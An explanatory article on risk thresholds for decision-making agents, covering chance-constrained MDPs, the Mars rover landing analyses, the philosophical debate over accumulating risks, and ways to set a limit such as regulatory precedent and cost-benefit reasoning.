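# Risk thresholds for decision-making agents: specifying, encoding and checking a limit on the probability of bad outcomes

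## What a risk threshold is and how it differs from a penalty or a ban

A risk threshold, written Δ, is an upper limit on the probability that a particular bad event happens while an agent pursues its goal. The agent may be a robot, a spacecraft, the controller of a chemical plant or a piece of software that chooses actions one after another and cannot fully predict their results. Its designer chooses both the event, called the negative outcome, and the limit, and the agent does as well as it can within that limit. Operations researchers have used such limits since the 1950s, first in fuel supply and later in reservoir management. Around 2001, researchers began using them in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards.

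### Two landings on Mars

NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, landed in January 2004. Neither spacecraft could steer after entering the atmosphere, so the team had to make any final adjustment to the landing point by firing the thrusters during the approach. The plan allowed up to six such burns for each spacecraft. Every burn introduced execution errors, so the team needed a rule for when to leave the trajectory alone.

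Knocke, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2004), in *Mars Exploration Rovers Landing Dispersion Analysis*, describe how they got the number behind that rule. They divided the ground around each target into a few terrain types. For each type, engineers simulated landings and estimated how often the spacecraft would stay within its design limits, or "in-spec". For Spirit the figure was 97.6% on cratered plains, 89.4% on rougher "etched" terrain, and zero on ground that the team had marked as not survivable. A second set of simulations gave the probability of coming down on each type. Combining the two gave one number:

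P(in-spec) = Σᵢ P(landing on terrain i) × P(in-spec landing on terrain i)

If the estimated probability of a safe landing was at least 91% for Spirit, or 96% for Opportunity, landing risk was not a reason for another burn. A peer review had approved both thresholds in March 2003. The probability was one of several factors in the decision, but it could change a lot. In December 2003 Spirit's was between 38% and 47%, largely because the edge of a hazardous region ran close to the middle of the predicted landing zone. After a burn eight days before arrival it was 97%, and the team made no more burns. Opportunity's last burn raised its probability from 0% to 99%.

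The negative outcome was defined as "landing outside the design limits", and the thresholds on its probability were Δ = 0.09 for Spirit and Δ = 0.04 for Opportunity. People on Earth checked the risk against these thresholds. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) points out that this is not always possible. When the Curiosity rover landed in 2012, the descent took seven minutes and a signal took fourteen to travel between Mars and Earth, so the spacecraft had to manage the whole descent alone. A machine in that position can keep to a risk limit only if its own planning software includes that limit.

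### The formula and its terms

The standard model for such software is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. The agent also receives a reward, a number that measures the step's value to the designer. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the whole history, and it may choose randomly. Error states, which some papers call failure states or fatal states, are those that count as the negative outcome. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, treat them as final, so a robot that has fallen off a cliff collects no further reward.

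The problem for the agent is then to find the policy π that solves

maximise E[total reward under π] subject to Pr(negative outcome under π) ≤ Δ

A risk threshold limits the probability of a bad outcome over a whole run under a given policy. A single action has no risk in this sense until we know what the agent will do afterwards.

A three-state example from Brázdil and colleagues illustrates the formula. In the starting state the agent can play *a* or *b*. Action *a* earns a reward of 1, then leaves the agent where it was or puts it in an error state, with equal probability. Action *b* brings the agent to a safe stop and earns nothing. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.95. An agent that maximizes only expected reward plays *a* for as long as it can, which is worth about 1.90 but ends in the error state with certainty. Stopping after two plays is worth 1.475, with a risk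 of 0.75, and stopping after one is worth 1, with a risk of 0.5. A threshold of Δ = 0.6 therefore permits one play but not two. The agent can earn slightly more within the threshold by randomizing. If it plays *a* once and, when it survives, plays *a* again with probability 0.4, its total risk is exactly 0.6 and its expected reward is 1.19.

When no policy meets the threshold, Brázdil and colleagues look for the one with the lowest risk, breaking ties by highest reward. The algorithm of Ono, Pavone and colleagues first computes the lowest risk that any policy can achieve and, if that is above Δ, reports the problem as infeasible and stops. The choice between these approaches depends on whether the agent is free to do nothing. A delivery robot can stay in the depot if the problem is infeasible, but a spacecraft already falling towards Mars has no such option, so its designer needs the lowest-risk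 policy.

### Bans, penalties and thresholds

The simplest alternative to a threshold is a ban, which requires that the negative outcome never happen. In the formula this is the case Δ = 0, and very often nothing satisfies it. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) explain why for vehicles in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*. Whatever path a vehicle takes, there is typically some small probability that a disturbance will push it out of the safe region. A wider margin reduces that probability, but not to zero. On Mars, even a Spirit lander that was certain to come down on the best terrain at its site had an estimated 2.4% chance of exceeding its design limits, so a ban would have ruled out every landing there. It would also have forbidden both the trajectory with a 38% chance of success and the one with a 97% chance, giving no basis for choosing between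 them. A ban makes sense where a truly safe action exists and the designer can accept the agent taking it every time. In the three-state example, that means playing *b* at once, for a reward of zero.

Most MDP algorithms handle danger with a penalty instead. The designer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the bad outcome occurs, and the agent maximises the resulting expected reward. A penalty rules out no policy, so the agent always has one it can follow, and lowering the risk always raises its expected reward, other things being equal. But the agent will accept any probability of failure if the expected gain outweighs the expected penalty. As Ono, Williams and Blackmore object, even a very large penalty therefore does not guarantee a bound on that probability.

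The size of a penalty is also hard to choose. In the Mars landing simulations of Ono, Pavone and colleagues, the planner minimises the distance that a rover must drive after touchdown to reach its scientific targets. To control the landing risk with a penalty, somebody would have to decide how many metres of driving are as bad as losing the spacecraft. The researchers call such penalties arbitrary. Even with a fixed penalty, the probability of a crash would depend on the terrain and the locations of the targets, so it would differ from site to site.

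With a threshold, the designer instead sets the permitted probability of a bad outcome, and the computer works out the corresponding penalty from the problem. A planner can still use a penalty to meet a threshold. Askew (1974), in *Chance-constrained dynamic programing and the optimization of water resource systems*, did this for water supply. The procedure applies a penalty for failure and searches for the value that keeps the system within the permitted probability of failing.

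A threshold's weakness is that, unlike a penalty, it gives the agent no incentive to keep the risk well below the limit. If Δ is 9% and the planner can shorten the drive by a metre by raising the risk from 1% to 8.9%, it will do so. A designer who dislikes that can keep a penalty in the reward and add the threshold to it.

### Why this is different from disliking risk

In economics and much of reinforcement learning, "risk" instead means how much the agent's total reward, or return, varies from run to run. A risk-averse agent gives up some average reward for a more predictable one. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, observe that many applications need control strategies that account for the variance of the return. They describe two classical ways of being cautious. The first optimises for the worst case, which they find typically too restrictive. The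 second passes the returns through an exponential utility function, so that bad results weigh more heavily than good ones. García and Fernández (2015), in their survey of safe reinforcement learning, list criteria based on variance or the worst outcome separately from those based on the probability of visiting error states.

The variance of an agent's return does not determine its probability of a bad outcome. A robot that drives into the same ditch at the same moment in every run has a return with zero variance, yet it reaches the error state with probability 1. A prospecting robot that finds either a rich deposit or nothing has a highly variable return but may never be in danger. Variance also counts unexpectedly high returns as risk. Making an agent more cautious in general will often make accidents rarer, but their probability can't be read from the caution setting. Other measures consider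 only the bad end of the range, such as conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst stated fraction of cases. These measures also describe the size of losses, whereas a threshold limits the probability that a particular event occurs.

### From heating oil to reinforcement learning

The idea came from a scheduling problem at Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had to plan the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil when demand depended on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds addressed the problem in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (1958), and Charnes and Cooper set out the general method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). In *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall that the first model was a game against nature, with the weather as the opponent. They dropped it because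 the "clairvoyant malevolence" it ascribed to nature did not fit how weather behaves.

As the major supplier of a product of national importance, the company also had a policy of meeting all demand, which amounted to a ban on shortages. Some weather would make that impossible, and the researchers found that the company had already failed to meet demand several times and that measures outside its control had been needed to relieve the shortage. So they rewrote the policy as a rule that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time". They called it a chance constraint, which is a requirement that some condition hold with at least a stated probability. One advantage they claim for this form is that nobody has to list the exceptions beforehand, because the optimisation determines which combinations of events the plan will fail to cover.

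They were looking for a rule that turns observations into decisions as information arrives, which is already close to a policy in the MDP sense. Hydrologists made the connection explicit in the 1970s. A reservoir operating policy that maximises expected net benefit can have a significant probability of failure, and Askew's penalty search was a way to lower that probability to a chosen level. Later authors often cite Rossman's 1977 paper on reservoir management as the start of chance-constrained MDPs, but according to Ono, Pavone and colleagues, Rossman limited the expected number of failures. This is stricter than the same limit on the probability of any failure. If a reservoir fails 0.1 times per run on average, the probability of at least one failure in a run is at most 0.1, and it is lower if some runs have more than one failure.

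Geibel (2001) introduced the definition to reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*. Geibel considered MDPs with fatal states, defined the risk of a policy as the probability of entering one, and required that risk to be smaller than a number the user specifies. The reward is discounted, so that later rewards count for less, but the risk is not. If the risk were discounted too, a crash at step 500 would hardly count, and the limit would no longer apply to a probability. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, added a learning algorithm that needs no model of the environment. They tested it on a feed tank with random inflows, upstream of a distillation column, a task that control engineers had earlier posed as a problem with chance constraints. The reservoir papers seem to have been easy for later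 researchers to miss. Ono, Williams and Blackmore knew of no work on chance constraints in MDPs apart from Geibel and Wysotzki's, while Ono's paper with Pavone traces the subject back to Askew.

### Why designers and stakeholders ask for a number

Ono, Pavone and colleagues report that stakeholders usually want an explicit limit on the probability of failure, including for most space missions. Such a limit is appealing partly because people can state it without knowing anything about the reward function. Ono, Williams and Blackmore imagine passengers in a small automated aircraft flying from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts, with a storm and a no-fly zone in the way. The passengers ask for a stop over a scenic area and a flight of at most 60 time units. They accept a 1% chance that the itinerary fails, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering the storm or the no-fly zone. To get the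 same behaviour from penalties, they would have to assign values to a missed view and a flight into a storm in the unit the planner uses for fuel or time.

Different groups of specialists can also share a limit in this form. On the Mars mission, geologists mapped the hazards and landing engineers estimated how the spacecraft would cope with them. The navigators could then work from two percentages, and Knocke and colleagues say they aimed at those percentages more than at a fixed target ellipse on the map. Someone at the 2003 review who thought 91% was too low for Spirit could have objected without understanding airbags. Anyone with the simulation results could check whether a trajectory met the level.

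The probability itself is harder for an outsider to dispute. The in-spec figures for each terrain were uncertain by about two percentage points, and all of them were conditional on the spacecraft and its software working as designed. "In-spec" also didn't quite mean "safe", because the team counted every large fresh crater as not survivable, even though a lander would have survived in many of them. The team did this because the steep walls of these craters could mislead the altimeter and make the retrorockets fire at the wrong time.

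## Defining the bad outcome and the set of decisions the limit covers

Anyone who sets a risk threshold has to define the bad outcome as an event that either has or hasn't happened by the end of a run, because "harm" has no probability until it is defined this way. The Mars team did this when it counted every large fresh crater as not survivable, which determined what its percentages measured. The designer also has to say which decisions the limit covers. For a busy agent, a 1% limit on each action and a 1% limit on a year's work can differ in strictness by a factor of hundreds of thousands, and the best-known philosophical objection to risk thresholds is based on that difference.

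### From a harm to an event

Suppose an office uses a software agent to tidy its shared files, and the manager wants it to avoid losing important data. Two employees could disagree about whether a particular deletion counts. A usable definition would count a loss when the agent deletes or overwrites a file, someone asks for the file within 90 days, and the administrator can't restore it within a day. This definition provides a deadline, a person who decides, and a record to decide from, which the agent must not be able to edit. The threshold doesn't limit harms outside the definition, such as losing a file that nobody misses until the sixth month or emailing a confidential file to the wrong person. The definition also excludes files lost because the agent failed to back them up, so a designer who cares about harm from doing nothing has to add that.

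Some events depend on facts that nobody may ever learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that people can be unsure whether an act will kill someone, whether it breaks a promise whose details they have forgotten, or whether their own motive is to deceive. A court that wants to limit wrongful convictions may never find out which of the people it convicted were innocent. It needs an observable substitute, such as convictions that a higher court later overturns, which will miss some real cases. The Mars team's crater rule erred in the other direction by counting some survivable landings as failures. Such a rule uses up part of the permitted risk on harmless outcomes, but it keeps the true probability of harm below the threshold.

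Other harms are hard to define except in ordinary words. A company may want its customer-service agent never to humiliate anyone, and no list of forbidden phrases will capture that. The company can instead count humiliation as having occurred when at least two of three reviewers say it did, after reading the conversation and a written description of humiliation. The reviewers could be people or another language model, but their mistakes limit how low a threshold anyone can check. Suppose they recognise every real case but also flag 1% of harmless conversations. If humiliation occurs in 0.01% of conversations, they will flag about 1.01% of the total. If it is ten times as common, they will flag about 1.10%. To distinguish the two cases, the company would have to know the reviewers' error rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. It is worth testing the reviewers on some old conversations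 before setting a threshold.

### Several harms, several limits

A single threshold on the probability of "an injury" would treat a bruise and a death alike. Severity tiers, each with its own threshold, avoid this. For example, a delivery robot might have a yearly limit of 1% on the probability of causing any injury, 0.1% for an injury that needs hospital treatment, and 0.001% for a death.

The limit for each tier should cover every outcome at least that bad. Suppose a designer instead counts minor and serious injuries separately, limiting the probability of a minor injury to 1% and of a serious one to 0.1%. A robot with a 1.05% chance of causing a minor injury and a 0.01% chance of causing a serious one fails the test. A robot with chances of 1.00% and 0.06% passes, although it is just as likely to hurt someone and the injuries are worse on average. If the 1% limit covers every injury, both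 robots fail, and a designer cannot meet it by making injuries more serious. The number of people hurt can be handled the same way, with one limit for "at least one person" and a stricter one for "at least ten".

Harms of different kinds need separate limits too. Ono, Williams and Blackmore imagine aircraft passengers who set a 1% limit on the probability of a failed itinerary and a 0.0001% limit on the probability of entering a storm or no-fly zone. If the passengers had merged the two limits, the planner could have chosen a route on which storms accounted for nearly all of the allowed risk. With separate limits, the probability that at least one of the events happens is never more than the sum of the limits, whether or not the events are related.

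A designer who lists fifty kinds of collision and limits the probability of each to 0.1% has accepted up to a 5% chance of a collision. The danger is greater if the agent ignores any sufficiently improbable possibility, which Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls "discounting". An agent that ignores possibilities less likely than 0.2% would ignore all fifty kinds of collision. So when several listed events are ways for the same bad outcome to happen, that outcome needs its own limit too.

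### Per action, per job, per year, per copy

If each of n actions has an independent probability p of causing the negative outcome, the probability that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each action has a 0.1% risk of a bad outcome and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one bad outcome over 1,000 actions is about 63%. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a risk of about 0.001% per action. An agent that keeps each action's risk to 0.001% meets the 1% limit even if the actions are not independent, because the chance of at least one bad outcome can never exceed the sum of the individual risks.

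The table shows what "a 1% limit" means for four units of account in a hypothetical fleet of 100 copies of the same software agent. Each copy does 50 jobs a day on 250 days a year, and each job takes 20 actions, so the fleet takes 25 million actions a year. The calculations assume that all actions are independent and equally risky and that the agents use the whole limit.

| The 1% limit applies to | Risk this leaves for one action | Chance of at least one bad outcome in the fleet in a year |
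|---|---|---|
| each action | 1 in 100 | almost 100% |
| each job | about 1 in 2,000 | almost 100% |
| each copy, for a year | about 1 in 25 million | 63% |
| the whole fleet, for a year | about 1 in 2.5 billion | 1% |

Copies of one program are unlikely to fail independently, because they share the same flaws. Suppose each of the 100 copies has a 1% chance of failing during the year. The chance of at least one failure is 63% if they fail independently, but only 1% if they all fail together or not at all. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, but in the second, any failure involves all 100 copies. A limit on the probability of at least one failure is easier to meet when the copies fail together, so the designer also needs a limit on the probability of many failures.

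Another weakness of a per-action limit is that it depends on what counts as one action. An agent can delete 1,000 files with 1,000 commands or with a single command. If each deletion has an independent 0.01% chance of destroying something irreplaceable, each separate command passes a limit of 0.1%, but the single command fails because its risk is 9.5%, even though it deletes the same files.

### The two skiers

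Philosophers met this difficulty in a debate about moral absolutism, the view that certain acts are wrong whatever good they would do. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) asked what an absolutist should do when it is uncertain whether an act is forbidden. In their example, two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The marksman's moral theory requires killing a deliberate attacker in defence of others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who is a danger by accident. The marksman can't tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

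Suppose that the theory permits a shot if the probability of killing an innocent person is below 5%, and that each of two skiers independently has a probability p = 4% of being innocent. The theory then permits each shot on its own. But the probability that at least one skier is innocent is 2p − p² = 7.84%, so the theory forbids shooting both. An absolutist might answer that each shot should be judged separately. Smith and Jackson then suppose that the marksman can kill both skiers with one bullet. That is a single act with a risk of 7.84%, so the theory would forbid killing both with one bullet but permit it with two, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets decides whether killing them is wrong.

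Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every view on which some reason outweighs any amount of a lesser good. A risk threshold has the same structure, since no amount of reward can justify a policy whose risk is above Δ. Huemer describes three possible attitudes to an act that has a probability p of doing the forbidden thing:

- Zero tolerance rules the act out whenever p is above 0. Almost anything a person does has some chance of breaking a forgotten promise, so an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid nearly everything.
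- Maximal tolerance rules the act out only when p is 1. Almost nothing is that certain, so the prohibition would hardly ever apply.
- A risk threshold puts the cutoff somewhere in between.

Huemer argues against the threshold using a principle called "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" conditions exclude acts that interfere with each other. For example, if cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off, cutting the red wire is appropriate only if one doesn't cut the blue one. Shooting one skier doesn't interfere with shooting the other in this way, because it has no effect on whether the other is innocent.

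The same arithmetic applies when exceeding the threshold creates a duty to act. Huemer imagines a donor with $20,000 who believes that a probability above t of producing a great work of art outweighs any amount of poverty relief. Two artists need $10,000 each, and each has a chance slightly below t of producing a masterpiece. On this view, the donor ought to support both artists, because the chance that at least one succeeds is above t, even though supporting only one would be a mistake.

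Huemer prefers the penalty, which gives the forbidden thing a large but finite weight and multiplies that weight by the thing's probability. This handles combined acts smoothly because expected penalties add up, but it doesn't limit the probability of harm.

### Replies that keep the threshold

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in 2008 that moral constraints protect individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their view is that the marksman has to keep the risk of wronging each skier below the threshold, and that the chance of wronging at least one of them is irrelevant. Each skier faces a 4% risk of wrongful death whether the marksman shoots one or both, and whether the marksman uses one bullet or two.

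This works for the skiers but fails when several risks fall on one person. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) adapts a case from Smith and Jackson's later work in which a patient has three life-threatening conditions and the right drug for each is uncertain. If each drug has an independent 4% chance of harming the patient, all three prescriptions pass a 5% limit, but the full treatment has an 11.5% risk of harming them. Lee-Stronach also asks what it means for a duty to protect individuals. If the duty is to this particular patient, the reply works as intended. If it is a duty not to harm whichever patient turns out to be vulnerable, the risks add up across patients as before.

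Huemer gives a more damaging example against per-person limits. Suppose the threshold is 10% and a soldier can end a just war in any of three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it takes. Shooting the enemy leader's brother carries a 10.1% risk of killing one innocent man. Bombing a building carries a 10% risk of killing 500 innocent people. Having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroying it is certain to kill a million innocent people, but exposes each resident to only a 10% risk. The rule forbids the first option and allows the other two. A per-person limit is still useful because it stops an agent from concentrating all the risk on one person, but it can't replace a limit on total risk. If ten million people each face a yearly risk of death of one in a million, the expected number of deaths is ten per year.

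Hawley, also writing in 2008, proposed a rule with two steps: eliminate every option whose probability of breaking a prohibition is above the threshold, then choose the best of the rest. A planner with a chance constraint does something close to this. Lee-Stronach tests the rule on a doctor who has to treat thirty patients, each with a 90% chance of responding well to drug A and a 10% chance of responding well to drug B. The wrong drug harms the patient. Giving everyone drug A has about a 96% chance of harming at least one patient, so the rule eliminates it even if the threshold is 95%. Every other combination is more likely to cause harm, so the doctor has no permitted option. A designer would treat this as an infeasible problem. Brázdil and colleagues' fallback is to take the policy with the lowest risk, which gives the sensible answer of drug A for everyone.

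In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney (2018) uses stochastic dominance to argue that a threshold need not be arbitrary. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. Severity tiers defined as "at least this bad" allow the same comparison between policies. In Tarsney's example, someone has tickets for a big game but may have promised to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house that afternoon. The game is worth +20 and painting +5. If there was a promise, keeping it is worth +∞ and breaking it −∞, so the duty outranks any amount of enjoyment.

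Suppose the probability of a promise is .5. Painting is certain to be worth at least +5, while the game has only a 50% chance of that. Both have a 50% chance of being worth at least +20, but only painting has a chance, also 50%, of being worth +∞. So painting dominates, and it would be irrational to go to the game. If the probability of a promise is .49, the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least +20 against 49% for painting, and neither option dominates. The threshold is .5 in this simplest case. It falls to .4 if the home team has a one-in-three chance of losing, which would make the afternoon at the game worth −10.

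This derivation depends on treating a broken promise as infinitely bad and a kept one as infinitely good. If keeping the promise were worth only the +5 of an afternoon's painting, painting could never reach +20, so it would not dominate the game at any probability below 1. The threshold is also far too lax for serious harms. Tarsney concedes that a judge should not feel free to punish a defendant who has a .49 chance of being innocent, and presents the result as a minimum to which other principles could add caution. A designer who wants a limit of one in a million has to justify it another way.

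Tarsney proposes a principle for combined acts called Minimalism. Only the risks of simple choices matter, and whether a combination is permissible depends on the choices that make it up. The marksman may therefore shoot both skiers. Shooting both with one bullet still involves two choices, because the marksman controls separately whether each skier dies. But if the marksman can only shoot both skiers or neither, shooting both is a single choice with a risk of 7.84%, so it is forbidden, even though the same shot was permissible when separate shots were also possible. Tarsney calls this result "extremely counterintuitive" but accepts it as a consequence of the view.

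Minimalism also permits a great deal of harm. Tarsney considers a person who, 1,000 times in a lifetime, takes a .01 risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If the risks are independent, the probability of killing at least one innocent person is about .99996, and the expected number killed is ten. Minimalism allows all 1,000 acts as long as each is a separate choice. An absolutist might accept this, but a company that released an agent on the same terms should expect ten deaths, even though no action would breach its per-action limit.

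Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that moral views with strict priorities can cope with risk if they make better use of decision theory. In the thesis version of the argument, an official is deciding whether to raise a speed limit. The official chooses the option with the best expected result for public safety and uses passengers' enjoyment only to break ties. To stop remote dangers from deciding every choice, the official ignores any possibility that is much less likely than the most likely alternative. The example sets the cutoff at odds of 1 to 99, so the official ignores a 0.1% chance that drivers will become careless.

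The risk of carelessness on weekdays may be low enough to ignore, and so may the risk at weekends, even though the risk of carelessness at some point in the week is not. Lee-Stronach's answer is that the official has not yet finished describing the problem. The official should look at each period separately if the concern is for particular people, such as children who are out at weekends, but only at the total if the concern is that anyone at all will die. The contradiction disappears only once somebody has made this choice, which leaves one list of possibilities and one verdict. The official must also decide whether the cutoff applies to each decision or to a set of decisions, because ignoring an independent 0.1% risk of disaster in each of 1,000 decisions means ignoring a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

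A later proof in Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* suggests that this choice is unavoidable. It covers theories that judge each act by its own risk against a fixed threshold, without comparing it with the alternatives. Such a theory can't do all of the following: give a verdict on every act, permit some risky acts, forbid some acts that are not certain to do wrong, and treat equivalent acts alike. This is because permitted risks can accumulate until they equal a forbidden one. Theories that compare the available acts can avoid this problem. One way is to cap the value of doing good, which in engineering terms means combining a penalty with a capped reward. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, saving lives is worth at most 100 however many one saves, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000, so no number of lives saved can justify a risk of more than 10% of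 killing an innocent person.

Lee-Stronach leaves open another way to defend fixed thresholds, which is to apply them at only one level of description. The difficulty is choosing that level without being arbitrary.

### A limit on the whole plan

A threshold on the whole run, known as a joint chance constraint, makes that declaration. Suppose an agent with a 5% limit takes a 4% risk and comes through safely. The most it can then risk is about 1.04%, because 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104 ≈ 0.05, so it can't take a second 4% risk. Huemer's principle, which requires each act to be appropriate whether or not the agent does the other, therefore no longer applies. A whole-run threshold also gives the same answer for the marksman's two bullets as for one bullet, and for the 1,000 delete commands as for the single one.

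Huemer foresaw this reply and thought it might be plausible for pairs of acts, but not for policies that cover very many acts. If the threshold is 5%, a court system that convicted only when the probability of innocence was below a thousandth of that, or 1 in 20,000, would be far stricter than any real court. Over a million convictions at that level, it would still punish about 50 innocent people on average. To keep the chance of even one wrongful conviction below 5%, it would need the probability of innocence in each case to be below about 1 in 20 million, so a limit on the whole sequence would in effect abolish criminal trials.

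Huemer also objects that such a limit makes the right decision depend on irrelevant history. One jury may need only a 95% probability of guilt to convict, while another needs 99% because it has already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent. Tarsney likewise finds it implausible that one person may take a risk that is forbidden to another merely because the other has used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget".

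How much this matters for a designed agent depends on whom it serves. Nobody can complain if a spacecraft takes a risk in its first week and is more careful in its second. An agent serving the public is more like the juries, because two customers with identical requests could get different answers depending on how much risk the agent had already taken. The designer can avoid this by giving every request the same small share of the limit. Some of the permitted risk then goes unused on easy requests, whereas an algorithm that divides the permitted risk over time could have used it on harder ones.

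The designer also has to decide where the plan begins and ends. If an agent draws up a new plan for every task, with a fresh 5% limit that it uses in full each time, it has a 64% chance of at least one bad outcome over 20 independent tasks. The designer must also specify whether the count restarts after a software update and whether it includes risks from work that the agent hands to other programs. These choices concern responsibility as well as engineering. A natural boundary is everything that one operator deploys over a stated period, because that operator can answer for the total risk.

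Huemer's question about other people's acts becomes practical when an agent runs as many copies. If each copy counts only its own risk against a 1% limit, 100 independent copies can together reach a 63% chance of at least one bad outcome. If they share a single 1% limit, each gets about 0.01%, and that share shrinks whenever the operator adds a copy. Before a copy exceeds its share, it has to find out how much risk the others have used, so someone has to keep a shared record.

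For a large enough fleet, a low limit on the probability of "at least one bad outcome" becomes as unworkable as it is for the courts. The operator can limit the rate instead, for example to one lost file per 100,000 jobs. A rate limit doesn't have the skier problem, because if every job is within the rate, so is the average of any number of jobs. But it lets the total number of bad outcomes grow with the amount of work. That may be acceptable for lost files, which an operator can expect and compensate people for. An event that must not happen even once needs a threshold for the whole fleet instead, even if that means deploying fewer copies.

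## Setting the number: whose tolerance for risk, and on what grounds

Δ cannot be calculated from facts about the agent alone, because it depends on how much risk of a particular harm somebody will accept in return for what the agent does. Tarsney's answer to the charge that thresholds are arbitrary gives values too lax for serious harms, so designers need other ways to set the limit. They can copy a level that regulators already use elsewhere, work one out from costs and benefits, or ask the people the agent serves. They can also let the limit rise with the value of the task. These methods can give very different numbers for the same agent, partly because they are based on different people's tolerance for risk.

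### Borrowing a number from an established field

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed the limits that regulators apply to other dangerous technologies. The table shows some of these limits.

| Field | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
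| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion per year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

Many regulators also limit any one person's risk of death to one in a million per year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most regulators appear to have copied their thresholds from other industries or countries. Some looked for independent grounds. British regulators considered the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, and the US nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal. Regulators have no agreed figure for accidents that kill many people at once, and the Swiss acceptable level in the table is 100,000 times stricter than the British one.

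A borrowed figure can also mean something different when a designer applies it to software. Suppose a developer adopts the aviation limit and allows an agent a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per hour of operation. One copy running day and night would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of a catastrophe in a year. But 100,000 copies would run for a combined 876 million hours in that year, and if they failed independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 58%. An operator can add copies of an agent in minutes, whereas aircraft take years to build, so an hourly limit controls the yearly total much less for agents than for aircraft. A developer would also need billions of failure-free hours to demonstrate such a low rate by testing alone.

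The right figure also depends on how many hazards it covers. US regulators used to limit the risk from each of three rocket launch hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million. To simplify licensing, they replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. The old figure would have been about three times too strict as a limit on all launch risk.

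Geography and the existing level of risk raise further problems. The US nuclear regulator considers individuals within one mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles, but an agent with internet access can harm people anywhere. Reactor accidents also require a reactor, while cyberattacks happen even without AI. For such harms, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the absolute increase in risk that the AI causes, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The designer then has to choose a baseline for measuring the increase. If every company includes its competitors' expected systems in the baseline, each can excuse reckless behavior by pointing to the others.

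### Weighing harm against benefit and cost

Few regulators seem to have derived their limits from a systematic comparison of costs and benefits. The main exception is shipping. Its regulators used company revenues to estimate aviation's economic benefit per death, then applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

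Suppose a company puts the cost of a serious accident at $5 million, and its delivery robots have a 1% chance of causing one each year. Better cameras would cut the risk to 0.1% for $20,000 a year. Adding radar would cut it to 0.01% for another $180,000 a year. The cameras prevent an expected loss of $45,000 a year, so they are worth buying. The radar prevents an expected loss of only $4,500, a fortieth of its cost. The company would therefore buy only the cameras and set the risk limit, Δ, at 0.1%.

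Somebody had to put a price on the accident to get this number, even though one attraction of a threshold was avoiding such prices. The threshold still has an advantage over an ordinary penalty, because a board or regulator can settle the price once and give the engineers a probability to work with. But the number goes out of date when safety equipment becomes cheaper.

Many industries account for the cost of safety by setting two risk thresholds. Above the upper one, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce it. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This usually means reducing it until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. A measure that costs twice what it saves would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP might still require it. The idea comes from Britain's Health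 and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Critics call the principle vague and say it encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation.

To apply ALARP to an agent, the designer could use the upper threshold as the chance constraint and add a penalty of several times the estimated cost of the harm. The agent would then reduce the risk further wherever that was reasonably practicable.

Koessler and colleagues add that whoever sets the threshold has to decide whether it is worse to block an activity that was safe enough or to allow one that was too dangerous. The more they worry about allowing a dangerous activity, the lower they should set it.

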